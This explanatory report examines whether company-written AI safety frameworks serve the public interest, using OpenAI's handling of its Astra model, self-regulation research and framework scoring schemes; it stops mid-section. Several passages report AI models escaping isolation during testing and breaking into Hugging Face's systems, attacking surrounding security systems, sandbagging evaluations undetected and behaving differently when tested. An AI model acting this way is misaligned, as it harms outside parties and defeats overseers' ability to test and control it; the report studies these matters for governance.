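# Industry-led AI safety protocols and whether they serve the public interest

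## What a company safety protocol is and why its public value is in question

A safety protocol is any rule or procedure that an AI company announces for keeping its systems safe. The protocols that draw the most attention concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the most serious harms they might cause or help someone cause, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Public authorities set or approve the safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, but AI companies mostly wrote their own, and legislators have only recently begun to attach legal duties to them.

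The public interest includes the interests of everyone a company's AI affects, even people who neither own the company nor buy from it. A protocol can protect those people, or it can mainly protect the company's reputation, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which from the text.

### Commitments, frameworks and system cards

The loosest kind of protocol is the voluntary commitment, a promise that no law compels a company to make or keep. These promises tend to be short, and companies often make them jointly and to a government. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven firms promised to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, but named no specific test and no result that would keep a system off the market.

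A safety framework is a frontier company's main written protocol. It sets out which risks the company watches for, what it will do about them and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve of these documents. Nine had capability thresholds that were supposed to trigger a stated response, and eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Cohere's framework dealt largely with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others focused on catastrophic risks.

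When a company releases a new model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting it from theft. System cards contain few promises, but they give outsiders evidence of how the company applied its framework to a real product.

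### One rule, from risk to release

One rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how a framework works. It covers models that are dangerously good at breaking into computers, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI applied its highest level for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it judged Astra by the existing definitions.

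OpenAI's framework starts from "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reasons that a lone attacker with a model able to exploit flaws in all kinds of software could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves this account of the danger.

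OpenAI derives two thresholds from it: High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can use tools, without human help, to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's staff then run automated tests. They set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The advisory group receives a report of the results and can ask for slower work, such as trials by human experts. It then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, weighing the quality of the evidence as well as the scores.

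On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not on the list, which OpenAI then had to report to the maintainers. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

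OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain such a standard, and its worked examples of safeguards are for High models. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard when it already had a model to which the rule applied.

OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let compliant ones continue. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

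Before release, the advisory group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or ask for stronger protection. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used impossible or very hard tasks and gave the model an opening to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI backed up the model's own refusals with classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that can stop a task. This information is useful, but readers cannot tell from it whether Astra passed, because OpenAI has not set a figure for how much remaining risk is too much.

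OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group and may act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It had said that it would at first restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, reports the main findings, but neither it nor the two earlier announcements about Astra's threshold mentions what the advisory group recommended. OpenAI said in August that it would involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing, but under the framework the company chooses whether to involve outsiders, and none of them has a veto.

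### How companies came to write the rules

The joint promises came first, in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI went to the White House. The seven companies promised to test their systems, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, help outsiders report vulnerabilities, and publish their systems' capabilities and limitations. Eight more firms signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The White House called the promises a bridge to government action, so it did not present them as a settled system of control.

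In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, putting into practice an idea that METR had introduced that year. The company would name dangerous capabilities before they appeared and say what protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original version as including a commitment to pause developing and deploying models if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. OpenAI published its own framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

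Governments had two reasons to let the companies go first, expertise and speed. Finding out what Astra could do required access to an unreleased model, ideally in a version that rarely refuses dangerous tasks, and the skill to get the best performance out of it. The companies control that access and employ people with that skill. The models also changed quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level in any category; sixteen months later it had one that it could not clear. Even OpenAI had trouble keeping its own rules up to date. Axios reported that most of the framework dates from 2023, and in August 2026 OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach going beyond it.

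Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. Somebody therefore has to write rules for capabilities that do not exist yet. That seems a good reason to have the companies draft early. It is a weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance, since an outside checker can ask for test results without having designed the test.

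In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, and the AI protocols of 2023 came close to a pure form of this. In co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules under the supervision of a public authority. AI has moved partway toward co-regulation. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act also build on company frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Such laws can change who enforces a company's promises while still letting the company choose much of what it promises. Companies also continue to make purely voluntary agreements, and signed a new accord at the White House in September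 2026.

### Why outsiders have reason to doubt

Much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who had no say in the matter. In a modest example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with safeguards reduced to show their full strength. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to target it. Anthropic then disclosed, according to Axios, that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. An incident of this size is presumably far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, but it still affected an outside company.

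The company also knows much more than anyone checking it. OpenAI runs the tests, writes up the results and may redact what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. Outsiders can read the system card closely and still be unable to tell whether a number is right. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a reader of the original card had no obvious way to discover the mistake.

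Companies also have a financial incentive to release models, since they earn money from a release and lose money by delaying it. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company bears all of these costs, while other people get most of the benefit when an attack is prevented. Competition makes this problem worse. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. These conditions limit when OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the protection it gives the public still depends partly on what its rivals do.

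None of this proves bad faith, and the Astra episode includes evidence against it. OpenAI delayed valuable work and disclosed findings that reflected badly on it. It has also called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. A company has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, but they only partly match the public's, and outsiders cannot easily see where they differ.

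### Good wording, good conduct and enough protection

People who argue about these protocols often use evidence about one question to answer another. It helps to keep three apart.

A reader can judge from the text whether a protocol is well written. A good protocol has thresholds that a reader can understand, says who decides, and is specific enough that the company could be caught breaking it. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks from their text. They noted that written commitments may not match practice, and that they had scored only whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

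Much of the evidence about whether a company follows its protocol is inside the company. OpenAI's protocol, for example, calls for halting development of a Critical model. OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra and continued the rest. Whether that broke the rule depends on when OpenAI had specified the Critical standard and on what counts as "development", and its public announcements do not settle either point. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so by 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level. Stating an expectation is not quite making a promise, and loose wording of this kind makes a protocol easier to keep, so a clean record of compliance may mean very little.

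A company can follow its safety protocol exactly and still leave the public exposed if a rule covers the wrong activity or a safeguard fails. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. A threshold rule takes effect only when a test reveals a capability, so if a model hid what it could do, staff could follow the rule faithfully and never trigger it. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, although the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

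## Choosing the criteria for the public interest

An assessor should choose the criteria before reading a protocol, because someone who reads the text first tends to grade the company on whatever it does well. The criteria need to cover the protocol's wording, the company's conduct and the protection that people outside the company get.

The questions in the table draw on the economics of harm to third parties, research on when self-regulation succeeds, risk management in aviation and nuclear power, and earlier efforts to grade AI frameworks and govern corporate standards. Reading a protocol is enough to tell whether it covers outsiders, states a risk tolerance and makes specific promises, but answering the other questions requires evidence of what people actually do.

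| Question | Met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protocol cover harms to outsiders? | It names who could get hurt, including people who never use the product, and covers internal testing as well as release. | It considers only customers, or only harm after release. |
| Does it state and justify a risk tolerance? | It gives a probability and a severity, with reasons for both. | It promises to keep risk "acceptable" and stops there. |
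| Could the company break its promises visibly? | An outsider can name an event that would count as a breach. | The company promises to "strive" or "consider". |
| Does someone independent check? | People whom the company cannot overrule see non-public evidence. | The company grades itself. |
| Does the company publish the findings? | Methods and unfavourable results appear, with a reason for each omission. | Only a favourable summary appears. |
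| Does a breach have a consequence? | An outside body can impose a penalty or stop a release. | The company can apologise or change the rule. |
| Did affected people have a say? | They could object before the rules took effect, and the company had to answer. | They learned of the rules from a press release. |

### Why a promise needs a checker and a penalty

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. A factory that does not pay for the fish it kills will pollute more than it would if it owned the fishery. In AI, the outsiders include the company's own rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each firm has a strong incentive to cut corners because others would bear most of the cost. It therefore predicts that firms will take significantly less care than is efficient.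 This prediction is based on incentives, and companies do not always behave as its crudest version implies. OpenAI, for example, suspended some training in the summer of 2026. The prediction still gives an assessor a reason to ask whose losses a company counted when it decided how careful to be.

Some promises need more outside backing than others. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a firm can bind itself where it has a long-term business interest, such as avoiding downtime and data loss, but regulation or some other external force has to bind it where safety conflicts with its interests. By this reasoning, a promise to protect model weights from theft needs less backing than a promise to hold back a finished model that rivals are about to match.

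The American chemical industry offers an unusually well-measured case of self-regulation. In 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in India, its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme contained over 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. Firms did not need outside verification of their results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) compared the emissions of members and non-members from 1990 to 1996. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences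 between firms.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the study period. Anyone who looked only at the programme's members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the programme. An assessor who finds that an AI company's safeguards have improved since it published a framework could make the same mistake by crediting the framework.

By contrast, research by Joseph Rees, which King and Lenox cite, credits a nuclear power industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with great success in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency with the power to close plants, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success, because the industry also had fewer firms and less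 economic competition. King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and knowledgeable enough to catch a shirking firm.

Public health research mostly points the same way. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of policies against non-communicable diseases, found that evaluations almost always reported self-regulation to be ineffective. A public health organisation designed the one effective scheme to counter the alcohol industry's own. In another case, companies complied closely with voluntary guidelines, but these did not match the Attorney General's recommendations. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* describes such agreements as usually vague and hampered by limited monitoring. For AI, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) likewise calls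 for clear definitions and public verification.

AI developers probably have more to fear from a disaster than a snack maker has from an advertisement, so the public health results may be too pessimistic a guide. *Healthy people and healthy profits?* acknowledges that voluntary schemes cost the public relatively little and may produce better compliance than laws that governments struggle to enforce. A government that employs few AI specialists might reasonably start with a voluntary scheme.

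The consequence of a breach need not be harsh at first. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators work their way up a pyramid. They begin by persuading a firm, turn to deterrent penalties if it does not respond, and withdraw its licence as a last resort. A credible threat at the top makes persuasion at the bottom more effective, but a penalty that is politically impossible to impose will not sway firms. The book also describes "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority steps in if the firm fails to enforce them. Under a purely voluntary AI framework, firms write their own rules, but no public authority ratifies or enforces them.

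Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tests accountability by asking whether outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and have that body impose consequences. Rost's example of these parts working together is American regulation of medical devices that use AI. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reported harms, holds advisory committee meetings in public, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. However, most of the devices are narrow systems that the agency's reviewers can still assess. Frontier models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so publishing the results reveals less than it would for a simple statistical tool.

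### How much risk, and who accepts it

Aviation has long had a numerical limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a comparable limit for AI, ideally expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where the harm can't be quantified, a company could describe a scenario and set a maximum probability for it. One of the paper's illustrations is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

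An assessor should ask for both the probability and the amount of damage, because two risks that few people would regard as the same danger can have the same expected loss. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of $500 billion both come to an expected loss of $5 million a year.

The tolerance then has to connect to something staff can measure. Campos and colleagues pair a threshold for a risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, with a threshold for a control indicator, such as how well the company protects the model from theft. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of these quantities determine the third. If a company lets the score rise to 80% without improving security, it has accepted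 more risk, even if it doesn't say so. If it cannot reach the required level of control, it has to pause development.

Readers can easily mistake a capability threshold for a tolerance. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, specifies a severity but no probability. Campos and colleagues observed in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe. Companies set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

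A figure also needs a justification. Nuclear engineers work forward from an initial fault to its possible consequences, and backward from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it, estimating the likelihood of each step. AI developers have a much thinner record of failures to draw on, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking a test score to a real-world risk remains difficult. A company might fairly object that a single number would suggest more precision than it has. It could instead publish a range with its assumptions, which would give critics something to correct, as an adjective would not.

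People also disagree about who should choose the number. Campos and colleagues say that in principle regulators should do it through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation. In the meantime, they want companies to consult the public and to justify any departure from the norms of other industries. One company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% on consultation. The argument for leaving the matter to experts is that most people cannot judge how likely a model is to help build a weapon. Rost's criteria, which come from political theory, weigh against leaving it to experts. They require authorities to give people reasons they could reasonably accept and a practical means of challenging decisions that affect them. Defendants in some American courts lack such a means because they cannot inspect COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether they will reoffend, or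 contest the data that goes into it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Experts are better placed to estimate a danger, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much of it other people should have to accept. A legislature or regulator can use the experts' estimate and make that decision in public. A company that does both may decide sensibly, but the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to its decision.

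### Who gets a seat

Supervision by a regulator only partly solves the problem, because the regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of 96 Australian agencies. The agencies were more cooperative and less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired many inspectors from that industry. These conditions help officials and companies trust each other, but they also make capture and corruption easier. Frontier AI meets several of them, since it has few companies and they employ many of the people who understand the models.

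The remedy in *Responsive Regulation* is "tripartism", which gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. The group might be a trade union for workplace safety, or an environmental group for pollution. It could be captured too, so the book proposes that rival groups be able to take its place. The book describes its case for tripartism as purely theoretical, and *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that it underrates the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, still holds that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless some third party takes part.

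An assessor can look for more modest signs that outsiders had a say. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* is an open letter to bodies that write corporate standards, mainly with climate and energy in mind. Its signatories include Oxfam, Transparency International and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Several of its ten principles concern who takes part:

- Standards bodies should disclose their funding and define their categories of participants precisely, so that a company cannot pass as civil society.
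- No single interest should dominate, and industry should not choose the people who represent everyone else.
- Consultations should allow enough time for groups with little money to take part.
- The body should show how it handled each contribution, including why it rejected some, and publish the criteria it used to weigh them.

Other principles concern the quality of the result. Participants should not be able to override scientific evidence or human rights law by vote. The bodies should publish their members' interests and set cooling-off periods for people who move between them and industry. Auditors should be independent, face limits on selling other services to the companies they assess, and hear from workers and affected communities. A standard should require continuing improvement, since a simple pass mark can entrench the status quo.

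An AI company that writes its own framework fails the test of balanced representation, because only the company has a vote. It could still publish the objections it received and its replies. The principles fit jointly written standards better, though critics already complain that industry dominates these. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the European bodies that set AI standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in this finding, but Mueller (2025), who favours AI standards, also accepts that industry can capture them. Mueller thinks careful institutional design and government support can manage the problem.

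### One protocol, two verdicts

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) turns much of this into a grading scheme. Assessors use 21 indicators to grade a framework from A to F on seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for mistakes and surprises. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, which depends on whether its promises are achievable and whether staff have reasons to keep them and the resources and independence to do so. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could tell if the framework is adequate and being followed.

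The grades can come from a survey of independent experts, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. All three methods have drawbacks. For example, surveys are cheap but rigid, and participants in a Delphi study may defer to the most eminent expert. The rubric also doesn't fully cover the public interest. It has no criterion for whether affected people had a say, and its incentives for compliance apply to the company's own staff but include no outside penalty for the company.

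The rubric does not weight its criteria, although Alaga and colleagues doubt that they are equally important. Weighting would matter a lot in judging one of their hypothetical frameworks, which gets an A for transparency, Bs for external scrutiny and empowerment, a C for robustness, Ds for credibility and compliance, and an E for feasibility.

Suppose a journalist and a legislator's aide accept all these grades, count an A as 5 and an F as 0, and agree that the framework needs an average of 3, equivalent to a C, to pass. With equal weights, the framework scores exactly 3. The journalist gives half the weight to transparency and external scrutiny, reasoning that an open company will get caught and corrected, and spreads the rest evenly. The framework then scores 3.45 and passes. The aide gives half the weight to credibility, arguing that publishing the details of a weak safeguard does not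 stop an attack. With those weights, the framework scores 2.58 and fails.

Both assessors' weights are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. The journalist's weights work for comparing how candid companies are. If a legislature is deciding whether to rely on the protocol instead of passing a law, the aide has the better argument, though it might be better still to set a minimum grade for credibility that openness could not offset. Combining the grades into one score also means treating the step from F to E as equal to the step from B to A, which nobody has shown to be justified. Alaga and colleagues recommend reporting a grade for each criterion because a single score loses too much information. The same caution applies to larger exercises, such as the 65-criterion study by Stelling and colleagues and the AI Safety Index.

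Assessors may also disagree about the grades. Rost, who worked alone in rating six governance arrangements, acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably grade borderline cases differently. Publishing the evidence for each grade at least lets readers find where they disagree with the assessor.

### Which harms count

Most frontier frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, which Alaga and colleagues define as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs. There is good reason for this, since a company has limited staff and some harms on that scale would be irreversible. But it excludes a great deal, including incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

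Critics want a much wider scope. *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Linis-Dinco, 2026) accuses the guidance of treating AI's harms as manageable business risks and ignoring the exploitation of labour behind the technology. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters from that year and found that all of them supported independent oversight but had different priorities and few signatories in common. One, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, stressed the competition that drives companies and countries to pursue new capabilities. Another, from 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the rich world, stressed that this competition deepens existing inequalities. Participants at a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* argued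 that any red lines for AI should draw on the knowledge of affected communities.

A narrow protocol can still be good if the company states its limits and other rules cover the rest. However, a high grade for managing catastrophic risk should not be treated as a judgment of the company's overall effect on the public. Present harms are also easier to check than catastrophic risks because they have already happened and there is a record of them.

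Military use is harder to judge because there may be no public record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes defence and intelligence systems as the least likely to have such a record and the most likely to cause irreversible harm. Governments have legitimate reasons for secrecy about weapons and intelligence, so it is unreasonable to expect full publication. A protocol can still specify whether its rules apply to military customers, and whether officials with security clearance from outside the agency using the system can check compliance. If it specifies neither, an assessor should not assume that its civilian promises also apply to military use.

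### Counting the cost of caution

A strict protocol can also harm the public by delaying something useful. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) replies that no field with major public implications has flourished without regulation, and that bad rules result from poor design. This is a fair answer to the view that rules and progress are incompatible, but it does not help to judge whether a particular delay is justified.

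When a safety protocol delays a model's release, an assessor has to separate the company's loss from the public's. Shareholders may lose a month of sales, but the public loses only the benefits it could not get from models already on the market. Postponed benefits usually still arrive, whereas some harms are permanent. Even so, a drug that comes a year late may come too late for some patients. Campos and colleagues allow for such arguments by letting a company depart from other industries' risk norms if it documents its reasons, for instance in a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

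Safety rules may also favour the large companies that helped to write them. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, takes a bigger share of a small firm's budget. Costs that grow with use, such as the computing power for OpenAI's monitoring, fall more evenly on large and small firms. When a large company asks for regulation, its motive is often unclear. According to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, British retailers and manufacturers asked the government for stronger measures to create a level playing field. A firm may want that because its rivals ignore the voluntary rules.

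Regulating only part of an industry can limit the burden. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the unregulated firms then keep up competitive pressure, and the regulator's mistakes do not affect the whole industry. Laws that cover only large frontier developers have a similar structure. But a small firm's model could be as dangerous as a large firm's, so for safety purposes an exemption should depend on what the model can do.

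### Public opinion and the public interest

Opinion polls show what people think of a company or a technology, but they do not measure how well a protocol protects them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The industry created Responsible Care to improve its environmental and safety performance and, through that, its image. King and Lenox point out that a trade association in this position can protect its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution. A recovery in the polls would therefore not have shown that the industry was polluting less.

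Public opinion still matters to an assessor, especially on how much risk people are willing to accept. But a majority may accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority, or may not know about it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* therefore says majorities should not be able to override scientific evidence or human rights. Ayres and Braithwaite go further and doubt that any objective standard separates public from private interests. They propose that competing groups argue over what the public interest is in each case, with access to the same information as the regulator. A poll can be evidence in that argument, alongside test results, incident reports and testimony from people who have been harmed.

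## Scoring what a protocol promises

Two organisations have built detailed schemes for grading companies' public documents. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scores the text of safety frameworks against a long checklist. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades a wider range of company practices from A to F. The highest marks were 34% from SaferAI and a C+ from the institute's panel, but these are hard to interpret without knowing the method behind each.

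### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, along with the relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
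- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would trigger action.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it addresses part of it. A decent treatment with important gaps earns 50%, and increasingly thorough ones earn 75%, 90% and 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked that both had treated the companies consistently.

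Meta scored 28% on how well it defines its risk tolerance, which is the average of three equally weighted criteria. The first requires at least a description in words, and Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. The second requires probabilities, and Meta got 10% for hoping that its work would encourage research on quantifying risk. It got 0% on the third, which requires a severity multiplied by a probability.

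That average makes up 80% of the score for risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, including whether it consulted the public or a regulator, and Meta got 0% for this. Its risk tolerance score was therefore 22%, still the highest of the twelve. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation. The other 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and matching safeguards, where Meta got 29%. Meta therefore scored 27% for this group, and its overall score, the average of all four groups, was 21%.

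The maximum score for each promise is the product of its weights. A perfect definition of risk tolerance is worth 7 points out of 100. A perfect policy for pausing when safeguards are not ready is worth 3.25, and full marks for consulting the public or regulators on the tolerance are worth less than 1. Anthropic got half marks for its pause policy, so deleting the policy would have lowered its total by about 1.6 points, to roughly 33%. In February 2026, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Losing that promise would barely change the total, even if a reader considered it the most important one in the document.

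### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
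| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who drew on nuclear power and aviation, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry would naturally fall short. To answer the objection that they ask too much, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion, as shown in the last row of the table. A company that adopted the leading existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

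The 54% figure is slightly less reliable than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability. G42, for example, got 90% for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues note that such promises may be easier to make when a company is under little pressure to keep them, and they don't claim that a practice that suits one company would suit another.

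Several of the weakest areas are ones that matter most to outsiders:

- No company got more than 22% for risk tolerance. xAI named a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control of a model.
- Nine companies got 0% for looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three got no more than 10%.
- The median was 6% for ways of showing that a capable model will not cause harm through its own actions. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
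- No company got more than 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.
- Seven companies got 0% for internal audit, and all twelve got 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The companies scored better on explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Ten got at least 50%, although in most cases the chief executive keeps a great deal of discretion.

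The gap between the median and the combined best is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but few companies adopt them, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, a legislator could reasonably require an internal auditor or a named risk officer now, since banks have long had both. Companies required to calculate a probability of catastrophe would probably produce one, but it might not be reliable.

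The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, so the 34% score applies to a version no longer in force. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings that same month, which makes the update a better source for current scores.

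### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's summer 2026 index, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern promises, but many concern what a company has done or disclosed:

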